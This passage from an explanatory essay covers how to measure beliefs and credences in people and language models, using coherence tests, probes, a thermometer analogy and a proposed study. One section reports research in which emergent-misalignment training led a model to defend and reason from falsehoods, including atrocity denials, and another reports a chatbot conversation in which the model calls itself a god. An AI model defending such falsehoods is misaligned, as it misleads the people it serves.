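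In one example, a model put the chance of a small fall in a share price at 0.4000, the chance of a small rise at 0.3833, and the chance of one or the other at 0.8167. The first two add up to only 0.7833. The bettor stakes a third of a pound on each of the three events:

- She buys the bets on a small fall and a small rise, for 26.11p altogether.
- She sells the bet on one or the other, for 27.22p.
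- Whatever she wins on the bets she bought, she owes on the one she sold, so she keeps 1.11p whatever happens.

The measure also shows how far the answers are from coherence. They become coherent if we raise the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lower the third by the same amount, and changing each probability by less than that would not be enough. By this measure, Nora's answers of 74% for rain, 58% for rain and a late train, and 26% for rain and a punctual train would guarantee a profit of 3.3p.

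Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock, for 100 combinations of stock and date. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events these ranges can form, each in a separate conversation. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2p per £1 for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9p for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

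In the noise model, people's incoherence comes from random error. Random error explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Irrelevant remarks, including "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way," made its answers less coherent. If a remark like this pulls the answers about both an event and its opposite towards 70%, they will add up to more than 100%. A remark that shifts all the answers consistently does not necessarily cause incoherence.

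When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. The model may be able to make its answers consistent when it gets the questions together, but this does not show that the answers it gave separately came from one coherent opinion. Andrews and Sarkar say they are measuring the coherence of responses, which may not correspond to beliefs. Coherent answers can also be implausible, as they would be if a model were certain that every share price would rise by 150% tomorrow.

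### Which answer is the belief?

Even a single question can yield more than one probability. A model can write a number, or researchers can calculate the probability that its next token is "yes". *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared the two methods on Qwen3.8-27B, using 480 pairs of questions, one asking whether a label applied to a text and the other whether it didn't. To be coherent, the two probabilities in each pair must add up to 1. The sums differed from 1 by an average of 0.293 with the token method and 0.122 with written numbers. The token probabilities usually added up to less than 1, whereas the written ones added up to slightly more than 1 on average.

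A third method is to ask a question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the model gives the same answer. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared all three methods on questions that take two steps, such as finding out who wrote a book and then where that person was born. A model shouldn't be more confident about the whole question than about the second step once the author is known. It broke this rule 31% of the time with the counting method and 4.9% of the time with written numbers, but the second figure was low mainly because the model reported near certainty about everything.

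Matta and colleagues conclude that counting exposes incoherence in the model itself. By their own standard, this conclusion requires a method that gives the same result when the question is rephrased, but with counting, rephrasing changed the confidence by 16 percentage points on average. They also used only 16 answers per question, so chance alone could put two similar confidences in the wrong order. The violations of coherence could therefore come from the method, the model or both.

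### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a model's belief as a hidden cause of many of its answers. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which version of a social science survey produced the higher average result. For each case, they asked for three judgements of probability and 13 decisions, each in a separate conversation.

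Twelve of the decisions came in sets of three that should have the same answer. For example, a model had to decide whether to screen a patient under a rule to screen when the chance of disease was at least 20%, whether to screen if missing a case was four times as bad as a needless test, and whether to recommend a bet that gained 4 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 otherwise. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above 20%. The same calculation gives a 20% threshold for the second decision.

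The response model assumes that one number, *z*, lies behind all 16 outputs. For each decision,

log odds of "yes" = α + β × log odds of *z*,

where α and β are constants fitted to that kind of decision, and β is positive. A large β means that the model switches sharply from "no" to "yes" as *z* rises. Suppose β is 3 and the switch is at 20%. Then the model will say "yes" about 8% of the time when *z* is 0.1, half the time when it is 0.2, and 83% of the time when it is 0.3. The written probability varies around *z*, which fixes the scale. This assumption means that if a model's written probabilities are all too high, *z* will be too high as well. Such a bias could show up only as decisions that seem to switch at the wrong place.

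Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from the probability judgements and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. Replacing *z* with two hidden numbers did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the predictions remained accurate when they fitted the response model to two areas and tested it on the third.

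A single written probability captured over 90% of this predictive success in the best models. So if all the other answers let us order 90% of cases correctly, the written number alone would let us order at least 86% correctly. The strongest models also switched close to the instructed threshold however the question was framed. Weaker models often demanded a higher probability when the decision was a bet, as a risk-averse person might. Their answers still varied with a common *z*, but we couldn't take the numbers they wrote at face value.

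### Looking for beliefs in the activations

Smolin and Wilder infer *z* from behaviour and don't try to find it inside the model. To test a method for finding beliefs inside a model, it helps to know in advance what the model ought to believe. Suppose a hidden process is always in one of three states, A, B or C. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.7 or moves to one of the other two states, each with probability 0.15, and then emits a letter. The letter matches the state 60% of the time, and each of the other two letters appears 20% of the time. An observer who starts with equal credences in the three states and sees an A should then have credences of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 in A, B and C. After a second A, the credences should be about 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13. If the second letter is a B instead, they should be about 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17.

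We can plot each set of three credences as a point in a triangle. For some processes of this kind, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. Researchers call this pattern "belief-state geometry", but by "belief state" they mean only a probability distribution over the hidden states. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested whether the pattern appears in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers trained a network only to predict the next symbol and found that weighted sums of its activations closely reproduced the fractal.

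*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) reports a different fractal at an earlier stage of the calculation. The component of a transformer that gathers information from earlier tokens handles them in parallel, so it can't revise the credences one letter at a time. It roughly adds up a separate correction for each letter, giving less weight to older ones. In our example, after a long run of As, adding corrections would give a credence of 0.93 in state A instead of the correct 0.82. The next stage of the network produces the correct pattern, so a researcher who looked only at the earlier stage would get the wrong credences even though the network's final answer was right.

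These results are convincing because researchers can calculate the expected pattern before they examine the network. They can't do this for ordinary text because they don't know what hidden states a good predictor should track. To measure beliefs about cities or medicines, they have to train probes on statements they have labelled true or false.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, showed that such probes can easily mislead. They trained a probe on basic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and then told the model that it was "opposite day" and should give the opposite of every real answer. After two examples, the probe classified false answers as factual and true answers as not factual. It had apparently learned to detect the appropriate answer, which until then had also been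 the true one.

Lampinen and colleagues retrained the probe so that it worked on opposite day too. They then inserted a conversation in which a chatbot praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The probe still gave the right results for basic science, but its results reversed for questions related to the conversation. Another model had written the conversation, but this made little difference. A story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

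### Does the model believe its role?

The reversal might mean that the model's beliefs had changed, or that it was role-playing. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by having models play historical figures such as Darwin. They used statements that people believed at the time but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through a luminiferous aether. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also made each model assert a falsehood, challenged the model on it, and tested whether the model would use the falsehood in later reasoning.

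The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training. "Emergent misalignment" means that training a model on harmful examples from one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, makes it harmful more generally.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the falsehood | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper training in a character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
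| Harmful examples (emergent misalignment) | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns different falsehoods, including denials of historical atrocities, so we can't compare it exactly with the others. The first two rows show the effect of deeper training. After training on sample answers, the model took on the character almost perfectly but usually withdrew the character's false claims when challenged. Deeper training made it much more committed to those claims and changed its activations somewhat more.

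The probe may still be measuring something other than belief. Training on sample answers raised the old falsehoods' score by 0.05 to only 0.43, which implies that they scored about 0.38 before training. The probe may therefore respond partly to how plausible a statement is or how often it appears in print. Within each character, higher-scoring statements were more likely to survive a challenge, but the correlation was only 0.21.

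### Changing confidence from the inside

To test the use condition, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether behaviour changes. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and the option of not answering, much like the monkeys' third target. They calculated the difference between its activations on questions where it was more confident and those where it was less confident, then added or subtracted that difference as it processed new questions. The model declined to answer 66.5% of the time when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and 7.0% when they raised it.

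This is strong evidence that the altered activations affect the decision to answer, but weaker evidence that they represent a credence. Kumaran and colleagues defined confidence here as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of declining, so their intervention may have altered the model's inclination to decline as well as its estimate of being right. In other tests, the probabilities of answer tokens and the model's ratings of its own confidence each helped predict when it would decline. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures are partial readings of a richer internal state.

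### How firmly does a belief fit with the others?

A probe for single statements doesn't measure how beliefs are connected. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures how well a model's belief holds up given each of the other propositions the model doesn't disbelieve. The belief's stability is the share of those propositions on which its conditional probability stays above the threshold for belief. Suppose Nora's threshold is 0.7, and the only other propositions to consider are that the train will be late and that it will be on time. Her credence in rain is 0.92 if the train is late but 0.57 if it is on time, so her belief in rain has a stability of one half.

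Dies and colleagues used a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither, and applied it to sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*". Across 12 models, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for definitions of words. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in stability. Models also tended to have unusually fragile beliefs about the same propositions.

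They then compared pairs of beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model three times about each belief. The model's confidence moved more for the less stable belief in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. However, the typical difference was only one to three percentage points, and in 24 of the 36 the margin of error included zero. The measure also counted increases in confidence, so it doesn't show how often models gave in.

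The conditional probabilities are also unusual. In the logic that Dies and colleagues adopt, "given *x*, *P*" is neither true nor false when *x* is false, and they count only the probability that it is true. For Nora, the figure for rain given a late train would be 0.60 instead of 0.92. A belief can therefore look fragile because *x* is doubtful, even if *x* supports it. A second method, which corrects for this, ranked beliefs similarly but gave scores much closer to 1. We can therefore trust comparisons between beliefs more than figures such as 0.88.

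### Whose belief is it?

We might attribute a belief to the model as a whole, to the model in a particular conversation, or to the character it is playing. Smolin and Wilder tested how much the conversation matters. They had each of two models reason about each case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. Answers given after one piece of reasoning could help predict decisions made after another, but answers usually predicted decisions better when both followed the same piece.

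It makes sense to attribute the shared part to the model, and the rest to the model in that conversation. People's opinions also depend on what they have just thought about, but we can't return Nora to seven o'clock and have her think about her train again. A model's beliefs should also change when a conversation contains new evidence, so we can't require them to stay the same. The chakra conversation is a harder case, because a chatbot's claim to be a god isn't evidence that it is one. We could say that the model became gullible for the length of the conversation, or that the belief belonged to a character.

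Whether a belief is better attributed to the model or to the character it plays may depend on the belief. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the probe's results for basic science stayed much the same whatever the conversation was about, which favours attributing those beliefs to the model. Sturgeon and colleagues' results suggest that a Darwin character created by a prompt or sample answers has few beliefs of its own, while deeper training can begin to make the character's opinions the model's.

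### Is successful prediction enough?

Some sceptics deny that any of these methods could find beliefs. Murray Shanahan has argued that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a model succeeds. Evolution selected for reproduction, and people came to track the truth because that helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. But they accept that models may have no internal representation that meets their four conditions, and think that attributing beliefs to models would then be much less useful.

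Interpretationists, in Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's formulation, hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. The system doesn't need any particular kind of internal representation. On this view, the accurate predictions for the most capable models are direct evidence that those models have beliefs. Interpretationists can point out that people successfully attributed beliefs to one another long before anyone could examine a brain, and that people's answers are incoherent too.

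However, a simple calculator for kidney disease could do just as well on the medical cases. It would calculate a patient's risk from a formula and compare it with whatever threshold we set. One number would predict all its outputs perfectly, but few people would say it believed the patient was ill. An interpretationist could accept that the calculator has very limited beliefs, or reply that it can do only one task, whereas the same response model also worked for games and surveys.

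Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results. A measurement is valid in Borsboom and colleagues' sense only if a belief causes the answers. But a model might work out a similar probability in each of 16 conversations without already having an opinion about the patient. It is unclear whether asking the model would then measure a belief or create one, and the same is true for a person who had never thought about stock funds before being surveyed about them.

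## What would a sustained research programme need?

To check a method of measuring belief, we need to know what people believe, which itself requires a method of measuring belief. The scientists who built the first thermometers faced the same circular problem with temperature. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, explains how they dealt with it in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

### How thermometers became trustworthy

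A thermometer shows the length of a column of liquid. To convert that length into a temperature, we need to know how the liquid expands, and we can't test that without already knowing the temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, compares mercury, alcohol and water thermometers that all show 0° in freezing water and 100° in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50°, the alcohol one reads 44° and the water one reads 26°.

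Investigators began with how hot things felt. They noticed that fluids expand when things feel warmer, and built devices that showed changes in heat without measuring them in numbers. They came to trust these devices over their own sensations when the two disagreed. For example, caves feel warmer in winter than in summer, but Isaac (2019) notes in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* that they are actually colder in winter.

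In 1772 the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best liquid for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water. When the mixture should have been at 40° on his scale, halfway between freezing and boiling, mercury read 38.6°, alcohol 33.7° and water 19.2°. He chose mercury, but he had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. The chemist John Dalton rejected that assumption.

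In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault took on the more modest task of testing whether thermometers of one type still gave the same readings when he varied how they were made. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with crystal glass read 360.5°C and one made with ordinary glass read 354°C. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities never differed by more than about 0.3°C. Regnault still used mercury thermometers to correct for the air in the thin tubes of his apparatus, because the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly mattered.

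Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Scientists start with a standard they can't fully justify, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. Neither the theory nor the measurement has to be finished first.

However, instruments can agree and still be wrong. Critics of the potter Josiah Wedgwood's scale for the heat of kilns preferred other standards, but Chang argues that these were as poorly founded as his, and that their main strength was agreeing with each other. Isaac gives agreement more weight when the methods rest on different assumptions. For example, physicists calculated the number of particles in a fixed amount of a substance from the jiggling of tiny grains in water and also from the charge of the electron, and got similar values. By this standard, we learn little when a typed percentage matches a mark on a visual scale, because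 the same pull towards 50 could affect both. A match between a percentage and a choice among bets would be better evidence.

### Where belief differs from temperature

Bringmann and Eronen argue in *Heating up the measurement debate* (2016) that psychologists can learn from this history. Fixed points are one example. In 1776, even the best thermometers gave boiling points for water that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. *How scientists made temperature measurable*, by Granados Mateo, describes how De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to remove the air from water, which then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Scientists eventually got a reliable standard by using steam at a set pressure. The nearest thing to a fixed point for belief is a known chance, since someone who knows that 80 of 100 balls are red should have a credence of 0.8 in drawing red. The urn experiments in Pittsburgh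 showed that people's reports of known chances also depend on the conditions, so researchers would have to specify those too.

The comparison fails in other ways. Two investigators can look at the same column of mercury, but only Nora has direct access to her confidence, if anyone does. *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* (2024) adds that a person who answers questions about herself is both the object and the instrument. Regnault could change the glass without changing the air, but we can't replace the part of Nora that reports her confidence without changing the confidence itself.

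Regnault also assumed that a body has only one temperature at a time, so he could blame any disagreement on the thermometers. If Nora gives different answers to different questions, the questions may be flawed, but she may also have an imprecise credence, or several states that guide different actions. Some concepts, such as poverty, may cover too many things for one scale, and belief could turn out to be one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* reports Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt's view that we should represent such concepts with several measures.

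### Programmes that came close

Pfeifer and Douven (2014), in *Formal Epistemology and the New Paradigm Psychology of Reasoning*, proposed that philosophers and psychologists work together to test formal theories of uncertain reasoning. One of their examples is Adams' Thesis, the claim that "if A, B" is acceptable to the degree that B is probable given A. Philosophers had relied on it for decades without testing it. Igor Douven and Sara Verbrugge had one group of people rate how acceptable 30 such sentences were, and another group judge the conditional probabilities. The thesis held for sentences whose second part follows deductively from the first, but not for the whole set. For sentences based on inductive reasoning, the two sets of ratings were at best moderately correlated.

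Pfeifer and Douven also describe experiments in which people drew conclusions from premises with stated probabilities. Most people's answers respected the laws of probability, unlike the Dublin students' answers about the weather. But as in the breast cancer problem, the experimenters supplied the probabilities instead of measuring what people already believed. Different groups also answered the two questions about Adams' Thesis, so we can't tell whether the thesis was true of any one person. Pfeifer and Douven would not count this as a failure, since they say they aim to solve philosophical problems rather than describe how people reason.

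This kind of research works best when it compares precisely stated rival models. Suppose some evidence raises Nora's credence in rain from 0.80 to 0.90, and other evidence raises her credence in a strike from 0.20 to 0.30. If support is the increase in credence, both pieces of evidence give equal support. If support is the increase as a share of the remaining distance to certainty, the first gives 0.10/0.20, or 0.5, and the second gives only 0.10/0.80, or 0.125. Schupbach's *Experimental Philosophy Meets Formal Epistemology* describes an experiment in which people watched draws from an urn and rated how strongly the draws supported each hypothesis about which urn it was. The measure based on the remaining distance predicted their ratings better than its rivals did. A separate study found that such ratings depend on more than probabilities, so even this measure doesn't fit them perfectly.

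Forecasting tournaments produced far more data about individuals. An American intelligence research agency sponsored four, in which thousands of people gave probabilities for events such as the United Nations recognising a Palestinian state by a certain date. The aim was to test whether people's forecasts could become more accurate (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting tournaments*). The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, beat the crowd's simple average by training forecasters, grouping the best ones together and improving how it combined their answers. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) cites growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait.

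Because forecasters could revise their probabilities at any time, the tournaments also recorded how opinions changed. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, used these records to test whether people conditionalize, without having to know what evidence each person had seen. They measure movement by the square of each change in probability, and uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 0.5. If a probability changes from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

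(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

Someone who updates correctly can't expect her credence to rise or fall on average, so the average value of *q* is *p*, and the right-hand side averages zero. Suppose Nora's credence in rain is 0.80, and the next weather report will move it to 0.90 with probability 2/3 or to 0.60 with probability 1/3. Her expected movement is (2/3 × 0.01) + (1/3 × 0.04), or 0.02. Her uncertainty is 0.16 now and will average 0.14 after the report, so the expected fall is also 0.02.

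Among more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 events, movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. People who moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others. They may have overreacted to news, given too little weight to what they already knew, or reported steady opinions carelessly. A forecaster whose credence stays at 60% but who says 50% one week and 70% the next adds 0.04 to her movement without learning anything. Augenblick and Rabin find that small errors of this kind matter little but very large ones could inflate the result.

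We learn less from the tournaments about how one person's opinions fit together, because analysing one event at a time can't show whether a forecaster's credences in several events are coherent. In *How generalizable is good judgment*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave separate tests of coherence to the most accurate 2% of forecasters, who did as well as or better than other forecasters and undergraduates. However, the problems concerned matters such as medical tests and intercepted messages, not the events the forecasters had been following. In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) wrote that there was no good stand-alone measure of coherence, and developed a questionnaire to provide one. It tests how well people understand and apply probability, which again is a skill and not a belief state. In *Improving Accuracy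 by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of asking for probabilities, but they too used coherence to make forecasts more accurate.

In "Rational Irrationality" (2016), John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky told some Australians and Americans about the scientific consensus on climate change. The information made Australians more likely to accept that people are warming the planet, but made Americans who strongly supported free markets less likely to accept it. Cook and Lewandowsky fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram that uses probabilities to show how beliefs depend on one another. In the fitted network, distrust of climate scientists explained why the same evidence could move people in opposite directions.

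Derek Powell, Kara Weisman and Ellen Markman took a similar approach to childhood vaccines in "Modeling and Leveraging Intuitive Theories to Improve Vaccine Attitudes" (2023), using five surveys with 3,196 people in total. Their network model of these beliefs predicted how people's opinions would change after they read educational material, which is a stronger test than fitting the model to answers already collected. The model also helped them design a message that made people more favourable to vaccination.

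A network fitted to many people's answers may not describe any one person's beliefs. Suppose half of a group trusts doctors and thinks vaccines are safe, and the other half does neither. Trust will then predict belief in safety across the group, even if nobody would change their mind about vaccines after losing trust in doctors. Experiments that change one belief can show that it affects another on average, but some people may connect the two differently.

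### Seven requirements

A programme that avoided these gaps would need all of the following:

- **A formal target.** Researchers should state whether they want to recover a probability function, a set of them, ranks or outright beliefs. Otherwise nobody can say which answers would count against them.
- **Logically linked propositions.** We can't find incoherence in a person's forecast of a single election.
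- **Several methods for each belief.** The methods should have different weaknesses, so that a shared bias is less likely to pass for agreement.
- **Repeated measurement of the same person.** Without it, we can't separate a passing slip from a settled opinion.
- **An explicit response model.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the reading on an instrument from the result that we infer from it, and the number Nora types is only a reading.
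- **Rival models that predict different answers.** A good fit means little if someone with a quite different belief state would have given the same answers.
- **Shared data.** Augenblick and Rabin could run their test because other researchers had kept the forecasts and let them use the records.

### Twenty-four answers

A small study could meet all seven. Choose a date last spring and a train that Nora did not take. We ask about four propositions: that it rained that morning, that the train was late, that both things happened, and that at least one did. Records settle all four, so we can pay her for accuracy, and she has no taxi fare at stake. We use three methods:

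- She types a percentage.
- She fills in a price list with a £10 prize, which gives her matching probability.
- Without payment, she compares the proposition with a fair coin, using the 16 possible sequences of four tosses. Four well-chosen questions can place her credence within about six percentage points, and we count the result as one answer.

Two weeks later, we ask her everything again. Four propositions, three methods and two occasions give 24 answers. If her credences are coherent, three numbers determine all 24, apart from noise and the effects of each method.

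For the response model, we can assume that each method distorts credences along a straight line, so that

answer = *a* + *b* × credence + noise,

with its own *a* and *b* for each method. The noise model of Costello and Watts has this form, as does the line we used to recover credences from matching probabilities. We treat the coin comparisons as undistorted, which sets the scale much as freezing and boiling water did for thermometers. Suppose Nora's credences are the ones she had at the beginning, *a* and *b* are 0.1 and 0.8 for typed percentages, and they are 0.1 and 0.7 for the price list. Her average answers, in per cent, would be:

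| Proposition | Coin comparisons | Typed percentage | Price list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 80 | 74 | 66 |
| Late train | 65 | 62 | 55.5 |
| Both | 60 | 58 | 52 |
| At least one | 85 | 78 | 69.5 |

In every column, the first two numbers have the same total as the last two, because her credences are coherent and the *a*s cancel out, like the *d*s in the noise model. The model uses seven numbers: three credences, and an *a* and a *b* for each of two methods. Averaging over the two occasions leaves 12 answers, so the model could fail to fit them in five independent ways. The totals could fail to match for any of the three methods, and the typed percentages and the price list could each fail to lie on a straight line when plotted against the coin comparisons. The differences between the two occasions provide 12 more checks, since they should all be noise.

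If Nora's answers passed all these tests, and she never put "both" above "late train", a single credence function would be a good description of her opinions about that morning. Rival models predict other patterns:

- If she judges combinations by averaging, the totals can still match, but she will put "both" above "late train".
- If she has a stable but incoherent credence of 0.95 in "at least one", the totals will differ by 10 points in the coin comparisons, 8 in the typed percentages and 7 in the price list, on both occasions.
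- If she has exact credences in rain and in a late train but no idea how they are related, her credence in "both" will range from 0.45 to 0.65 and her credence in "at least one" from 0.80 to 1. Suppose she judges bets by their lowest chance of winning and has no other bias. In the price list, her answers for these two will add up to 125, against 145 for rain and a late train. If she types the middle of each range as a percentage, those totals will still match. We should also let her say "I can't decide" in the coin comparisons, which she should do over a wide range for the two combinations only.

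The design doesn't test models of outright belief. To test them, we could add a question about whether she thinks it rained, and another about what she would conclude if she learned the train had been on time.

Her answers might also suggest that she has no stable state. Suppose all three methods put her credence in rain near 0.80 in the first session and near 0.55 in the second, although she has learned nothing new. She probably worked out an opinion each time. If the methods disagree within each session and the disagreements change from one session to the next, we have no good evidence of a credence at all. But the methods may just be too noisy. To check, we can add questions with known chances, such as drawing a red ball from an urn with 65 red balls in 100. If she answers those consistently and the questions about the train erratically, the variation probably comes from her opinion rather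 than the methods.

We could learn little about one person from 24 answers. Mellers and colleagues describe a study in which 27 doctors estimated the probability of heart failure for 45 cases, five of which appeared twice. The two estimates for a repeated case differed by up to 10 points 62% of the time, and by more than 20 points 13% of the time. This suggests that a single answer has a standard deviation of roughly 8 points. If Nora is about as consistent and her errors are independent, the difference between the totals will have a standard deviation of 16 points for one method on one occasion, and 6.5 points when we average all six differences. An incoherence of 10 points would then be hard to distinguish from chance. With five pairs of events and 120 answers, the standard deviation of the average falls to 2.9 points, so we could detect a general tendency but not tell which pair it comes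 from.

### Cost, fatigue and the effect of asking

Suppose a typed percentage takes 10 seconds, a price list 30 seconds and a set of coin comparisons 40 seconds. Using all three methods for one pair of events, which involves four propositions (each event, "both" and "at least one"), then takes a little over five minutes per session. Five pairs take about 27 minutes. Ten events with every pairwise "both" and "at least one" make 100 propositions. Covering them all would take more than two hours per session and still would not directly measure beliefs about combinations of three or more events.

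Tired people may round more coarsely or default to 50, and a researcher could mistake either for a feature of their beliefs. Randomising the order of the methods and repeating an early question at the end would help detect this. Researchers could also give each person a random subset of the questions, which works well for estimating group averages but gives up the aim of describing one person's belief state. People also drop out of longer studies. Among the superforecasters in Mellers and colleagues' research, the response rate fell from 69% in one survey to 52% in another six months later.

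Asking people questions may also change what they think. When Nora has to consider rain and a late train together, she may think for the first time about whether one causes the other. Pfeifer and Douven report that people can change how they understand a task while doing it. In one series of problems about "if" sentences, slightly more than half of the participants began by answering in terms of conditional probability, but more than 80% of the answers fitted that reading by the end. If someone instead remembers and repeats the numbers she gave two weeks ago, her opinions will look more stable than they are. A longer gap would make this less likely but leave more time for her opinions to change.

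We can estimate some of these effects by having a randomly chosen group answer only in the second session. If the newcomers' totals miss by 12 points on average and the returning participants' by only 5, the first session probably made people more coherent. But this comparison can't show whether newcomers had an opinion before we asked them. For that, we would need a record of something they did earlier, such as whether they took an umbrella that morning or left home in time for the previous train.
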